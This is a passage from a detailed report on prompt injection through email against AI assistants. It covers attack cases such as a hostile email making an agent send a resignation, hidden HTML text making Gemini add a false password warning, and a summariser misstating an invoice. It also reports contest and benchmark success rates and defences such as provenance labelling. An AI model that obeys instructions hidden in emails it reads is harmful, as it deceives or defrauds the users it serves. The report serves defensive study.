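OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) compares prompt injection with online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The post is about Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, but it includes an attack through email. A user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While doing so, the agent finds a hostile email in the inbox and follows its instructions to send the user's resignation to the chief executive.

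OpenAI discovered that attack with a language model it had trained to find injections, rewarding it when an injection succeeded. The attacking model drafts an injection, and a simulator returns a record of how the browser agent would respond, including reasoning that OpenAI doesn't show to outsiders. The attacking model then revises its draft and tries again. OpenAI uses the successful attacks to train the agent to resist them. Seeing the hidden reasoning should give the company an advantage over criminals, but the post includes no figures on how much safer the agent became.

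The same post advises users to avoid broad requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". This is sensible for an agent that can act, because a vague request makes it harder to tell when the agent has strayed from it. The advice protects less against leaks, as the Superhuman case shows. It is also harder to follow now that tasks can start when an email arrives, because the user has to write the instructions before knowing what the email will contain.

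By March 2026, OpenAI was putting more emphasis on limiting the damage from successful attacks. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* argues that the most effective attacks have come to resemble the tricks con artists use on people, and that filters on incoming text don't usually catch them. A filter would have to detect a lie to recognise such an email, often without the necessary background. OpenAI suggests treating an agent like a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to deceive the worker, so it caps the refunds.

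ChatGPT's equivalent of the cap is a check called Safe Url. It looks for cases where ChatGPT is about to send information from the conversation to a third party, then either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for approval. OpenAI says most of the attacks it knows of fail earlier because the model doesn't comply. Safe Url is a better last defence than an email filter because it checks outgoing information and doesn't have to judge the sender's intentions. But it has to cover every way information can leave. In the September flaw, the data went to another ChatGPT account, and a check designed for outside web addresses might well have missed that.

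### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI offers a stricter setting, Lockdown Mode, to people who are likely targets. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations in February, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June. The company intended it for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and wrote that most users don't need it.

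Lockdown Mode turns off features that could be used to send data out. Deep Research and the agent that acts on websites stop working, ChatGPT cannot display images in ordinary answers, and web browsing uses only stored copies of pages, so no live request goes to an outside server. These restrictions are deterministic. They would have prevented ShadowLeak, for instance, because it attacked Deep Research.

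Lockdown Mode would have done less to stop ZombieAgent from persisting. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* states that the setting doesn't change Memory. Hostile instructions can also still reach ChatGPT in the material it reads and make an answer wrong. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that the setting will keep data from leaving, and users can turn it off for a single chat.

On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks connectors' live access to outside services where that access conflicts with its protections. In workspaces that an organisation manages, it doesn't automatically disable every connector, so administrators have to decide which ones to keep. OpenAI advises them not to allow any action whose result an attacker might be able to see. The calendar leak that Miggo found in Gemini used such an action.

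OpenAI has also changed how it describes the danger. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had stated in an earlier version of its help page that prompt injection "is not currently a major risk". On the current page, OpenAI calls it "a known security risk" whenever an AI system processes untrusted content. An assistant connected to a mailbox does this every day. On a personal account, OpenAI's strictest protection may require giving up the live connection.

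## Hidden text that changes what an email summary says

An attacker can also do harm without taking anything from the mailbox. If text in a stranger's email can change the summary, the recipient may phone a fraudster or pay the wrong account.

### One email, two versions

An HTML email contains text and instructions for displaying it. Those instructions can make a passage too small or too faint to see, or keep it off the screen. A summariser may work from the underlying source, where the hidden passage is as readable as the rest. Its summary can then be accurate to the source but contradict what a person would see on opening the email.

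Some legitimate emails also contain hidden content. Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, gives the example of emails with several layouts, only one of which appears on the reader's phone or computer.

Hidden text doesn't always reach the model. Arntz (2026) explains in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, written for the security company Malwarebytes, that this depends on how each tool extracts and prepares the email. This kind of attack could therefore work on one product and fail on another built on the same model.

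### A false alarm in Gmail

*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes how a researcher hid an instruction in an email. When the recipient opened the email in Gmail and clicked "Summarize this email", Gemini ended its summary with a warning claiming that the recipient's Gmail password had been compromised and giving a number to call. The attack needed no link or attachment, so a spam filter had little to examine. Mozilla's 0din programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws in generative AI, published the finding on 10 July 2025.

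0din rated the risk as moderate because an attacker could send such emails in bulk but still needed each recipient to do something. Automatic summaries were already weakening that requirement. TechSpot reported that Gmail's mobile app produced them without user intervention, although Google had introduced them only for longer threads. Figueroa gives no success rate, so it is unclear how often Gemini would have ignored the instruction.

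Other researchers had reported similar attacks on Gemini in 2024, and Figueroa notes that this one worked despite the defences Google had published since. According to Tom's Guide, Google replied that it had no evidence that anyone had used the method in a real attack, and that some of its defences were not yet in place. Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025) reported that Google also said it had updated its models to recognise such attempts and block phishing links.

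Google replaces an unsafe address in a Gmail summary with the words "suspicious link removed", but this wouldn't have stopped the false warning, which used a phone number instead of a link. Figueroa recommends scanning Gemini's output for phone numbers and urgent security language as well. Deleting every phone number would be a nuisance, since people often want the number from a plumber's email to appear in the summary.

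### Forcepoint's invoice

In August 2026 the security company Forcepoint published a more detailed test. In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney describes a summariser the researchers built themselves. An Outlook add-in sent each email to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, with a brief instruction to summarise it. The researchers prepared two emails that looked almost identical on screen and hid 472 characters in one of them. The recipient could see 537 characters of that email, but the model received all 1,009.

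The researchers decided which details to look for, then ran each email through the summariser ten times. All ten summaries of the altered email gave an invoice amount of €46,200, more than five times the real figure, and a false date of 3 September. None included the real deadline of 21 August or the name of a person mentioned in the visible text, and none suggested that the email contradicted itself. All ten summaries of the clean email included the deadline and the name.

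Forcepoint tested one message on one model and didn't test any commercial summariser. Its ten runs are weaker evidence than ten independent trials because it set "temperature", which controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words, to zero. Each run was therefore close to a repeat of the one before, so the runs show a stable result but don't measure how often such attacks succeed. Even ten independent successes would leave some doubt, because an attack that works three times in four will succeed ten times in a row about 6% of the time.

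The summariser also had no defences. Gibney calls this "the most vulnerable way a system like this could be built" and expects other models to give similar results in an equally unprotected system. That is plausible, but Forcepoint didn't test it. According to ReversingLabs, another security company, Gibney also said the measurements prove that the attack succeeds reliably in production conditions, which a laboratory add-in without safeguards can't prove.

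Steve Wilson, co-chair of a project on generative AI at the security organisation OWASP, told ReversingLabs that Forcepoint's test was "a good educational demonstration" of a familiar problem. In 2024, Johann Rehberger used emails with hidden instructions against Microsoft 365 Copilot, and Microsoft introduced its Prompt Shields classifier with an example very like Forcepoint's. The large providers have had at least two years to prepare for this attack, so their products may resist it far better. The result applies more directly to companies that build their own summarisers. Waseem Ahmed, an engineering manager at the security company Secure.com, complained in the same article that development teams keep releasing products with this known flaw.

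### What has turned up in real mail

0din and Forcepoint described demonstrations, but on 7 October 2026 the email security company Barracuda described a phishing campaign that targeted both people and their AI assistants. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the email looked like ordinary internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that rely on the sender's reputation. It had a password-protected attachment that led to malware or stolen login details. It also contained hidden instructions that could make an assistant's summary present the email as legitimate or urgent, in case the recipient had overlooked it.

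One of Barracuda's real-world examples is an invoice email with hidden instructions for a summariser to add a false priority action to change a supplier's payment details. An employee who followed the summary might then send money to the attacker.

Barracuda did not disclose how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino reports no confirmed case in which an assistant obeyed the instructions or anyone lost money. Arntz's article for Malwarebytes, published five days later, relies on the same research, so it isn't a second sighting. Barracuda's earlier *Threat Spotlight* (2025) similarly reported that the company's analysts had found malicious prompts inside harmless-looking emails.

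*Million Email Phishing Campaign Uses Text Salting* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Barracuda identified more than a million phishing emails with hidden text. According to OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026), the text was harmless filler meant to make the emails look innocent to security filters. It might confuse a summary, but its purpose was to get the emails delivered.

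Filters seem to be the usual target of hidden text. Bertiger and Wescott, of the email security company Sublime Security, reported in May 2026 that attackers most often try to convince an AI filter that a malicious email is benign. One fake cloud-storage notice contained the text of a real Adidas newsletter, and a fake health-insurance message included a passage from a romance novel. Bertiger and Wescott call this indirect prompt injection, although the newsletter text doesn't give a model any instructions. They say more familiar attempts, such as telling a model to ignore its previous instructions, make up less than 1%, but they don't specify of what total. They thought attacks on assistants that manage a mailbox were still mostly demonstrations.

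Wescott told IT Brew that there had been "a few dozen" unique cases of the filler tactic in the week of the interview, but "We did not see it work". In June, Sublime described a phishing campaign with a more explicit injection. *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) concludes that it was also aimed at security scanners, and reports that Sublime's own scanner caught it. TechInformed reports that Proofpoint, another email security company, found hidden instructions in a phishing email that posed as a Gmail password notice.

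Estimates of the number of victims are also imprecise. In *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler l'IA d'entreprise* ("How email-borne prompt injection attacks can target corporate AI"), written for the security company Darktrace, Addison (2026) reports that prompt injection has only a handful of confirmed victims but names none of them. The article's two examples are ShadowLeak, which Radware's researchers tested on their own mailbox, and a technique that affects AI web browsers.

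Darktrace also found that the number of its customers' installations showing signs of possible attempts had risen by 90% since late 2025. It gives no starting figure, so the rise could be from 10 to 19 or from 1,000 to 1,900. Addison acknowledges that the cause of the signs isn't always certain.

Criminals have shown interest in these attacks. Tarre (2026), in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, reports that sellers on closed forums advertise injection tools from about $150 a month. Wilson had also seen signs of criminal interest, but no evidence that this was "a routine, large-scale email attack technique yet". That is a fair reading of the published evidence, which includes attempts to manipulate summaries but identifies no one who was deceived by a manipulated summary. Successful attacks may have gone unreported, since a victim might blame an ordinary mistake by the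 assistant.

### When the summary replaces the email

People judge an email partly by details that a summary leaves out. In the user study in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated 35 phishing emails that a language model had written. They tended to be less suspicious of an email when they found the sender more credible (a correlation of −0.44) or the email more personal (−0.49). A correlation of −1 would mean that suspicion always fell as the other rating rose. These correlations are moderate and don't prove that one rating caused the other.

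The participants read whole emails, so the study didn't measure the effect of summaries, but it does suggest that an unconvincing sender or a generic greeting can make people suspicious. A summary may omit the greeting and the full address, and it replaces clumsy wording with the assistant's own fluent prose, even when the email contains no hidden text and the summary is accurate. Readers usually still have some of these clues, since a mail program's message list shows the sender's name, but a briefing that combines twenty emails may leave them with fewer.

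A manipulated summary also has the authority of the company that provides it. Mitch Ashley, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, says in Security Boulevard's *Google Gemini AI Flaw Could Lead to Gmail Compromise, Phishing* that the false password warning appears trustworthy because it is part of Gemini's summary. Apollo Raines, a software developer whom Arntz quotes, argues that people have learned to distrust email but not their assistants. The argument is plausible, but neither offers measurements. In Arntz's example, someone ignores a suspicious email and later asks for a summary of the inbox, which presents the same email as an urgent recommendation.

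Opening the email sometimes reveals that the summary is wrong. Suppose the cleaning company had hidden a lower price in its quote, and Copilot's summary gave £600 a month where the visible text said £900. An office manager who opened the email would notice the difference. One who compared suppliers using only the summaries might choose the company and discover the real price when the contract arrived. That would be annoying but fixable, whereas money sent to a fraudster may be gone before anyone checks.

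In the 0din case, the recipient already had the email open. Nothing in the email contradicted the false warning, and a reader could easily think Google had added its own security notice. Figueroa suggests that Google separate the text Gemini writes from the material it quotes, and let users see why a line appears. A suspicious reader could then check the warning, although many people would see no reason to.

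Barracuda recommends that a person approve payments and changes to suppliers' details. The approver has to check the original email or, better, phone the supplier on a number already on file, because a manager who relies on the same false summary adds no protection.

### Searching for text the recipient can't see

Wilson advises defenders to start by looking for hidden text, which is easier than recognising a hostile instruction. Software can compare what the recipient will see with what the model will receive, and flag emails with a suspicious amount of invisible text. It doesn't have to judge anyone's intentions. Older fixes to mail software worked because the dangerous item had a recognisable form, and this check gives defenders the same advantage against hidden text.

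A provider could use the comparison to block emails, but it would also block some legitimate mail. Cisco Talos found hidden content far more often in spam than in legitimate email over about a month in the summer of 2025, but legitimate messages in its sample used the same styling for tracking images and alternative layouts. The sample consisted of emails that customers had reclassified, so it doesn't show how common hidden content is in ordinary mail.

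It is safer to deliver the email and give the model only the text the recipient can see. Gibney recommends this, and Figueroa advises providers to remove invisible text before it reaches the model. A newsletter's summary would lose almost nothing. If the filtering works, it stops hidden instructions however the attacker words them, including those in the 0din and Forcepoint demonstrations.

Deciding what counts as visible is difficult. An email with several layouts shows different text on a phone and a laptop, and a faint passage may be readable on one screen but not another. Raines expects an arms race in which each new way of encoding text creates a new vulnerability. Darktrace combines several signals, looking for an unusual concentration of instruction-like phrases and giving them more weight if the sender has hidden them.

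None of this helps when the misleading text is in plain view. Ashley points out that an attacker could put an instruction in the disclaimer at the bottom of an email, which recipients can see but seldom read. The EchoLeak test email, whose instructions seemed meant for the employee, might also have passed such a check. A fraudster may not even need to instruct the model, because if an email falsely says that a supplier's bank details have changed, an accurate summary will repeat the false claim.

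Gibney also recommends checking the model's output against the source. Software could confirm that every amount, date and phone number in a summary appears in the visible email, which would have caught both Forcepoint's €46,200 and the phone number in Gemini's false warning. Omissions are harder to catch. Forcepoint's altered summaries left out the real deadline, but every summary leaves out some details, so software would have to determine which ones the reader needed.

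## Tests of email assistants and designs that limit a stranger's message

Most of the attacks described so far have no reported success rate. One working demonstration proves that a flaw exists, but it doesn't show which defence a company should choose or how often an attack would fail. Other researchers have measured success rates, which range from almost zero to more than 90%, depending mainly on how skilled the attackers were and how often they could try.

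### A contest with a simulated mailbox

Between December 2024 and April 2025, Microsoft and academic researchers ran a public contest in which anyone could attack an email assistant for prize money. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) report in *LLMail-Inject* that 839 participants made 461,640 submissions.

The organisers filled a mailbox with invented emails and connected it to an assistant that could read and send mail. Each submission was a single email from a stranger, which was placed in the mailbox before a simulated user made an innocent request. At two of the four levels, the user asked for a summary of the latest two or ten messages, so the hostile email always reached the model. At the other two, the user asked about a project or a quarterly budget, and the email had to seem relevant enough for retrieval to select it. Participants won by making the assistant send a particular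 word to a particular address. At the hardest level, the assistant also had to send a profit forecast from someone else's email, so a successful attack stole data from the mailbox.

The conditions favoured the attackers. They knew which defence they faced, could try as often as they liked, and learned after each attempt whether the email had reached the model, avoided detection and made the assistant send something. Someone attacking a real mailbox would rarely get such feedback. But the attackers never saw the assistant's answers or its standing instructions.

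The assistant ran on a small model, either Microsoft's Phi-3-medium or OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The organisers tested Microsoft's Spotlighting, which marks outside text, and its Prompt Shields classifier. They also tested TaskTracker, which looks for signs that a model's task has changed by comparing its internal activity before and after it reads an email, and an "LLM judge", a second language model that looks for injections. Some participants had to get past all four defences at once.

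In the first round, about 3,000 of 370,724 submissions (less than 1%) succeeded completely. Roughly 180,000 escaped detection, but most of those had no effect on the assistant. The emails that the defences caught were about seven times as likely as those that escaped to produce exactly the message the attacker wanted (12% against 1.7%). Attackers who disguised an instruction well enough to fool a detector often seem to have hidden it from the assistant too.

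The 1% figure makes the defences look better than they were, because participants submitted many drafts before finding one that worked. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore also calculated the share of teams attempting each task that eventually succeeded. The table gives that share for GPT-4o-mini at the hardest level, and the average number of submissions successful teams made there before their first win.

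| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Submissions before first win |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 55 |
| Spotlighting | 53% | Not given |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 165 |
| LLM judge | 32% | 535 |
| All together | 17% | Not given |

Results varied very widely between teams, but the order of the averages is clear enough. Microsoft's own classifier was the weakest defence, and its researchers had no commercial reason to exaggerate that.

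False alarms complicate the ranking of the defences. When Abdelnabi and colleagues ran them on 1,000 real business emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company, the classifier flagged none, the LLM judge flagged 5%, and all the defences together flagged 10%. At that combined rate, someone who receives 80 emails a day would have about eight wrongly flagged. The researchers accept that this is too many for a real product without further adjustment.

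For the second round, the organisers improved the classifier and the judge's instructions, and blocked first-round attacks and close paraphrases of them. Nobody in that round beat GPT-4o-mini with all the defences switched on. That is encouraging, but the round had only a quarter as many submissions as the first and used only the two summary tasks. Because the organisers changed several things at once, they can't tell which change helped.

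The collected attacks also worked on models that had not been in the contest, succeeding 58% of the time against GPT-4o, 47% against GPT-5 mini and 23% against GPT-5. They succeeded 32% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, although fewer than 5% of attacks had succeeded against it on older tests. Those tests mostly reuse a few fixed templates, so a developer can train a model to resist the templates without making it much safer against human attackers.

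In a smaller experiment, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks. Ninety worked against GPT-5.4-mini and ten against GPT-5.2. Newer models may well be harder to fool, but nobody revised the emails that failed, which a determined attacker would do.

### Sixty-three real applications

The contest used a purpose-built assistant, but Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, tested 63 email applications available to users and took control of all of them. Across 870 tests, they needed fewer than two attempts on average for a first success.

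In separate controlled trials, the researchers' attack worked 353 times out of 480, or 74%. Standard injections from earlier research worked only 5% to 8% of the time. A developer who tested an assistant with only those standard injections might reasonably have thought it fairly safe.

Wu and colleagues told 67 vendors about their findings. Twenty-two formally acknowledged the risk, and the work led to 16 CVE numbers. The other 45 may have disagreed, fixed the problem quietly or never read the message, so their silence isn't evidence either way.

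### What the laboratories publish

Model developers also report injection rates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, includes results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems. Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks from its public contests that had worked on several models and ran them in 37 scenarios. The table shows how likely an attacker was to succeed at least once within a given number of attempts.

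| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran the tests, and Anthropic chose to publish the comparison. The conditions were not quite equal because the Claude models had Anthropic's general blocking classifiers switched on. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested the other models through their public services, which may or may not include similar protection.

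Attack success rates from different months aren't comparable, even for the same model. In July, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reported a rate within 15 attempts of 2.0% for Opus 5, 16.5% for Muse Spark (the best model from another company), and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By September, Opus 5's rate was 4.8%, most likely because the benchmark now included nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks.

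The benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks. Anthropic also reports very different results from tests with Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns from its failures. A new, stronger version of Shade made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Without special protection against injections, 57% of its attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded. Anthropic then added "probes", which check incoming material for signs of an injection before the model acts on it. The rate fell to 13%, but Shade still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

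Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, because Gray Swan had trained Shade on the same scenarios. A separate classifier for cybersecurity risks had sent many of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack in the run without probes was on that model. This is a good result for Fable 5.1 itself, but customers use the whole product, including the older model.

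Other settings were much safer. When Fable 5.1 operated a computer through its screen, two of Shade's 2,800 attempts succeeded. In a browser test with ten attempts in each of 110 environments, 29 attempts succeeded without safeguards and none succeeded with all of them on. In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* had reported a similar result for Opus 5, with no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. That headline may be too optimistic. Anthropic's testers had developed the September browser attacks against an older model, so the test measured resistance to existing attacks more than to attacks developed against the model being tested.

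鲍 reports in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* ("OpenAI: GPT-6 shows stronger resistance to jailbreak attacks") that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% against indirect injections in October 2026 and GPT-6 Luna scored 95.80%. If those scores are the share of attacks the models resisted, about 3% and 4% got through. But 鲍 doesn't give the number of attempts, so readers can't properly compare these figures with Anthropic's. VentureBeat praised Anthropic's earlier report on Opus 4.8 for giving separate results for each setting, which it said other companies don't do.

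Anthropic's results have no separate category for email assistants. The nearest is probably "tool use", where Fable 5.1 scored 0.0% within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. That is an excellent score, but Wu and colleagues' results are a reason to be careful about scores against known attacks.

### What 1% means for a mailbox

A rate of 1% sounds low, but an attacker can send more than one email. If each hostile email has a 1% chance of success, it has a 99% chance of failure. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that 100 such emails all fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

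1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

At 0.1% per email, an attacker who sent 100 emails would have about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who sent 1,000 would have a 63% chance. Reducing the rate to a tenth therefore gives real protection, but it mainly makes the attacker send more emails. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* likewise calls a 1% success rate, measured against an adaptive attacker, a "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem".

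Real attempts are not fully independent, however. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that attacks on that 2025 model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have been 38% after ten and over 99% after 100. (The measured 63% matches the calculation above only by coincidence.) Some attacks or situations must have been much harder for the model than others, so later attempts added less than the formula predicts. If a model always responds the same way, sending it the same email 100 times is no more likely to succeed than sending it once.

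The attacker may also not care whose mailbox the attack works on. An email with a 1% chance of success, sent to 10,000 people whose assistants read it, would succeed about 100 times on average. That average holds even if the successes aren't independent, and they may well come in clusters because many people use the same assistant. Anthropic points out that one email sent to a thousand inboxes could affect every assistant that summarises it. But sending so many copies would give ordinary spam filters a better chance of detecting the email.

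### Helping the model to resist

One family of defences, which includes training, classifiers and the marking of outside text, tries to lower the success rate.

Developers commonly train models to follow a ranking, often called an instruction hierarchy, that puts the provider's rules first, then the user's request, then anything in an email. GPT-4o-mini had this training, and participants in LLMail-Inject found it harder to fool than Phi-3. The two models differ in many other ways, so the training may not be the whole reason.

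Developers also train models on new attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that OpenAI trained by self-play, in which a system improves by competing against itself or a similar opponent. OpenAI uses it to find weaknesses before a wider release, and writes that its latest models had already "saturated" the usual tests, meaning that those tests could no longer show much improvement. Such a tool lets developers train a model against far more attacks than people could write, but the model learns from the attacks that GPT-Red finds, and a person may think of others.

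Because attacks are rare, even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports a detector that correctly classified more than 93% of examples drawn from LLMail-Inject, with false alarms on fewer than 3% of clean ones. If one email in 10,000 contained an injection, a detector with a 3% false-alarm rate would flag about 300 harmless emails for every hostile one. If it blocked everything it flagged, people would lose a lot of legitimate mail, and if it only warned them, they would soon ignore the warnings.

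Their test was also easier than screening a real mailbox. The method turns an email into a vector and measures how far it is from the vector of a clean version of the same email, but a newly arrived message has no clean version to compare with. The researchers recommend the detector as a first line of defence and accept that attackers might write emails to get around it.

The number of emails an assistant reads at once may also affect how often attacks succeed. Teams attacking GPT-4o-mini had the least success when the user asked about only two emails, and did better when the model was given ten. The hostile email was also in a different position, so the number of emails may not be the cause. If it is, a morning briefing drawn from a hundred messages would be riskier than a summary of one thread.

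A more promising approach is to consider what the user wanted. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that a defence should check whether an instruction is meant for the assistant or the person, and whether the proposed action fits the user's request. This helps with the problem that made Copilot's classifier miss the EchoLeak email, since "please send the report" is normal in an email but suspicious if it makes an assistant send a report when the user asked for a summary. The defence still has to assess each case, and it will sometimes be wrong.

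These defences take little away from the user, since an assistant with a well-trained model can still read everything and combine it freely. They are also the only defences that can help the model write an honest summary of a dishonest email. But none of them can guarantee that a particular attack will fail.

### Limiting what the email can cause

The other family starts from the assumption that some emails will fool the model, and restricts what can happen next.

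Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, turns Willison's warning into a rule for designers. In a single session, an assistant may have no more than two of the following: exposure to untrusted input, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside. If a task needs all three, a person has to supervise it. The rule is broader than Willison's warning because it covers changes as well as leaks, so it also applies to an email that tells an assistant to delete files.

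Under the rule, an email assistant could write summaries on its own but would need a person's approval to send, delete or publish anything. A designer could instead let the assistant act freely but show it only mail from approved senders.

The rule is easy to explain, and a company can apply it without changing the model. But it depends on the designer recognising everything that counts as communication, and Copilot's designers didn't at first count every displayed image. Sessions are also an imperfect boundary, because ZombieAgent's instructions could pass from one conversation to the next through ChatGPT's memory.

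CaMeL, which researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich presented in 2025, works at a finer level. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to use two language models. A planning model receives the user's request but none of the emails, and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the emails but has no tools, so it can only extract information, such as a date or an amount. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each piece of information came from and who may see it, and checks those records before every action.

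The planning model never reads a stranger's email, so the email can't add a step to the plan. It can still affect the information used in a step. If the plan is to reply to an address found in an email, whoever wrote that email has influenced where the reply goes. The records are meant to detect this kind of influence.

Microsoft's FIDES uses information flow control, an older computer security technique in which software labels data and uses the labels to restrict where the data may go. According to PYMNTS, FIDES is meant to prevent indirect injections deterministically. Its labels record how far the system trusts each item and who may read it. The planner in FIDES can choose its next step after seeing earlier results, unlike CaMeL's planning model. If the planner reads untrusted text, its later decisions become untrusted too, and the software blocks sensitive actions. To avoid this, FIDES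 can store an email where the planner can't read it and have an isolated model answer a narrow question about it, such as whether it is an invoice.

### One invoice in a provenance system

Suppose a company unknown to the office manager emails an invoice for £1,150. The email includes a bank account for payment and an instruction for the assistant to send back copies of the firm's recent invoices. The manager doesn't open it, but on Thursday asks the assistant to add the week's invoices to the payments spreadsheet. A provenance system similar to CaMeL could handle this as follows.

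When the email arrives, the mail server labels all of it as outside text, including the subject line, the attachment and the sender's chosen display name. The label depends on how the email arrived, so no model has to decide whether the wording looks hostile. The system also records that the sender and the manager may both see the contents. The manager's own request is labeled as a trusted instruction.

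The planning model reads only that request. It writes a program to find the week's invoices, extract the supplier, amount, due date and account number from each, and add them to the spreadsheet. The reading model then receives the invoice and a form with four fields. The hostile instruction might mislead it, but it can only fill in the form and cannot search for other invoices or send them. The software labels all four entries as coming from that email.

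What happens next depends on the action:

| Action | What the software checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Show the amount to the manager | The manager may read the email | Allow, and name the sender |
| Add a row to the spreadsheet | Only the firm's staff can open it | Allow, and keep the label on the row |
| Send recent invoices to the company | No step in the plan does this, and the company may not read them | Block |
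| Reply with the amount, at the manager's request | The company already knows the amount | Allow, or ask first if the provider prefers |
| Save the account number for future payments | The number comes from an unknown sender | Ask the manager |

If another employee later asks the assistant to pay everything in the spreadsheet, the label shows that the account number in the new row came from a stranger, and the software can stop and ask. Without the label, the number would look like the firm's own data. If an outside accountant can also open the spreadsheet, the software should ask before adding the row, because this would show the manager's mail to someone outside the firm.

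When the software asks the manager to approve the bank details, it can state that they came from a company that has never written before. That gives the manager something to check, which a plain "Save these details?" does not. The software also asks only about the step that could cost money, which matters because people who see too many approval requests tend to stop reading them.

### What the limits cost

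Researchers often test such designs on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks involving email, calendars, banking and travel. CaMeL's designers report that it completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for a system without the defence.

The loss could be greater for a mailbox assistant. CaMeL has the most difficulty when the user wants the assistant to follow instructions in an email, as in "do what Anna asks in her last message". The planning model can't see Anna's message, so it can't plan the steps. People who want an assistant to deal with routine mail are asking for this kind of help. A designer could let the assistant follow instructions from trusted colleagues, but an attacker who took over a colleague's account could then instruct the assistant too.

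Labels can also spread too widely. If a model reads twenty emails together and one is from a stranger, the software usually can't determine which sentence in the answer depended on which email, so to be safe it has to label the whole answer untrusted. A morning briefing would almost always get that label, and any action based on it would then require approval. Reading each email separately avoids some of this, but then the assistant can't easily detect that two messages contradict each other.

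CaMeL's designers say it doesn't stop an email from making the assistant summarise it wrongly, if nothing else happens as a result. In the invoice example, a hidden instruction could make the reading model give the amount as £5,150, and the software would show the manager that figure, correctly labelled as coming from the email. The label shows only where the figure came from, so the checks on hidden text and amounts that Gibney recommended would still be necessary.

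The guarantee also covers only the actions that the software controls. Microsoft's image restrictions were deterministic too, but they failed because approved services forwarded requests to outside servers. A provenance system with the same gap would leak data even if its labels were accurate.

### What is in use in late 2026

Defences that help the model resist injections are now standard. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all train their models against injections or run classifiers, and usually do both. In Claude Cowork, its assistant for office work, Anthropic always runs probes that check incoming text. In Claude Code, its programming tool, the default is now "auto mode", which adds another classifier that blocks dangerous actions. An attack would have to get past both checks, but it could still succeed because both are classifiers and can miss it.

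Some products also use simple fixed limits. Copilot and Gemini have approval steps, and OpenAI has Lockdown Mode. Lockdown Mode is the closest of these to the Rule of Two, since it lets the assistant use private data and read untrusted text but blocks much of its contact with the outside.

It is much less clear whether any large mailbox assistant has a full provenance system. Microsoft developed FIDES and Google helped develop CaMeL, but a company can publish a design without using it in its own products. The ReLeak attacks suggest that Copilot had no full provenance system in summer 2026, because one that tracked labels through all of Copilot's tools should have blocked the leaks through saved files and the code interpreter. Microsoft has since closed those routes, but it hasn't said enough about the repairs to show whether Copilot now tracks a stranger's text or just has fewer ways to let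 data out.

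## Senders who never agreed: from Gmail advertising to AI assistants

Provenance labels protect a mailbox's owner from a stranger's email, but they don't help a client, patient or cousin who would rather not have an AI system process what they wrote. The recipient may have agreed to use the assistant, but it is unclear whether they can consent for everyone who writes to them. American courts faced this question more than a decade before AI Inbox, when people sued Google for scanning their email to target advertisements.

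### The 2013 ruling on Gmail

Between 2010 and 2013, people brought seven lawsuits over Gmail's scanning, which the courts combined as *In re Google Inc. Gmail Litigation*. Some plaintiffs had no Gmail account and had only exchanged emails with someone who did. The plaintiffs alleged that Google violated the federal Wiretap Act and several state laws by intercepting messages in transit so it could target advertisements and build profiles of its users.

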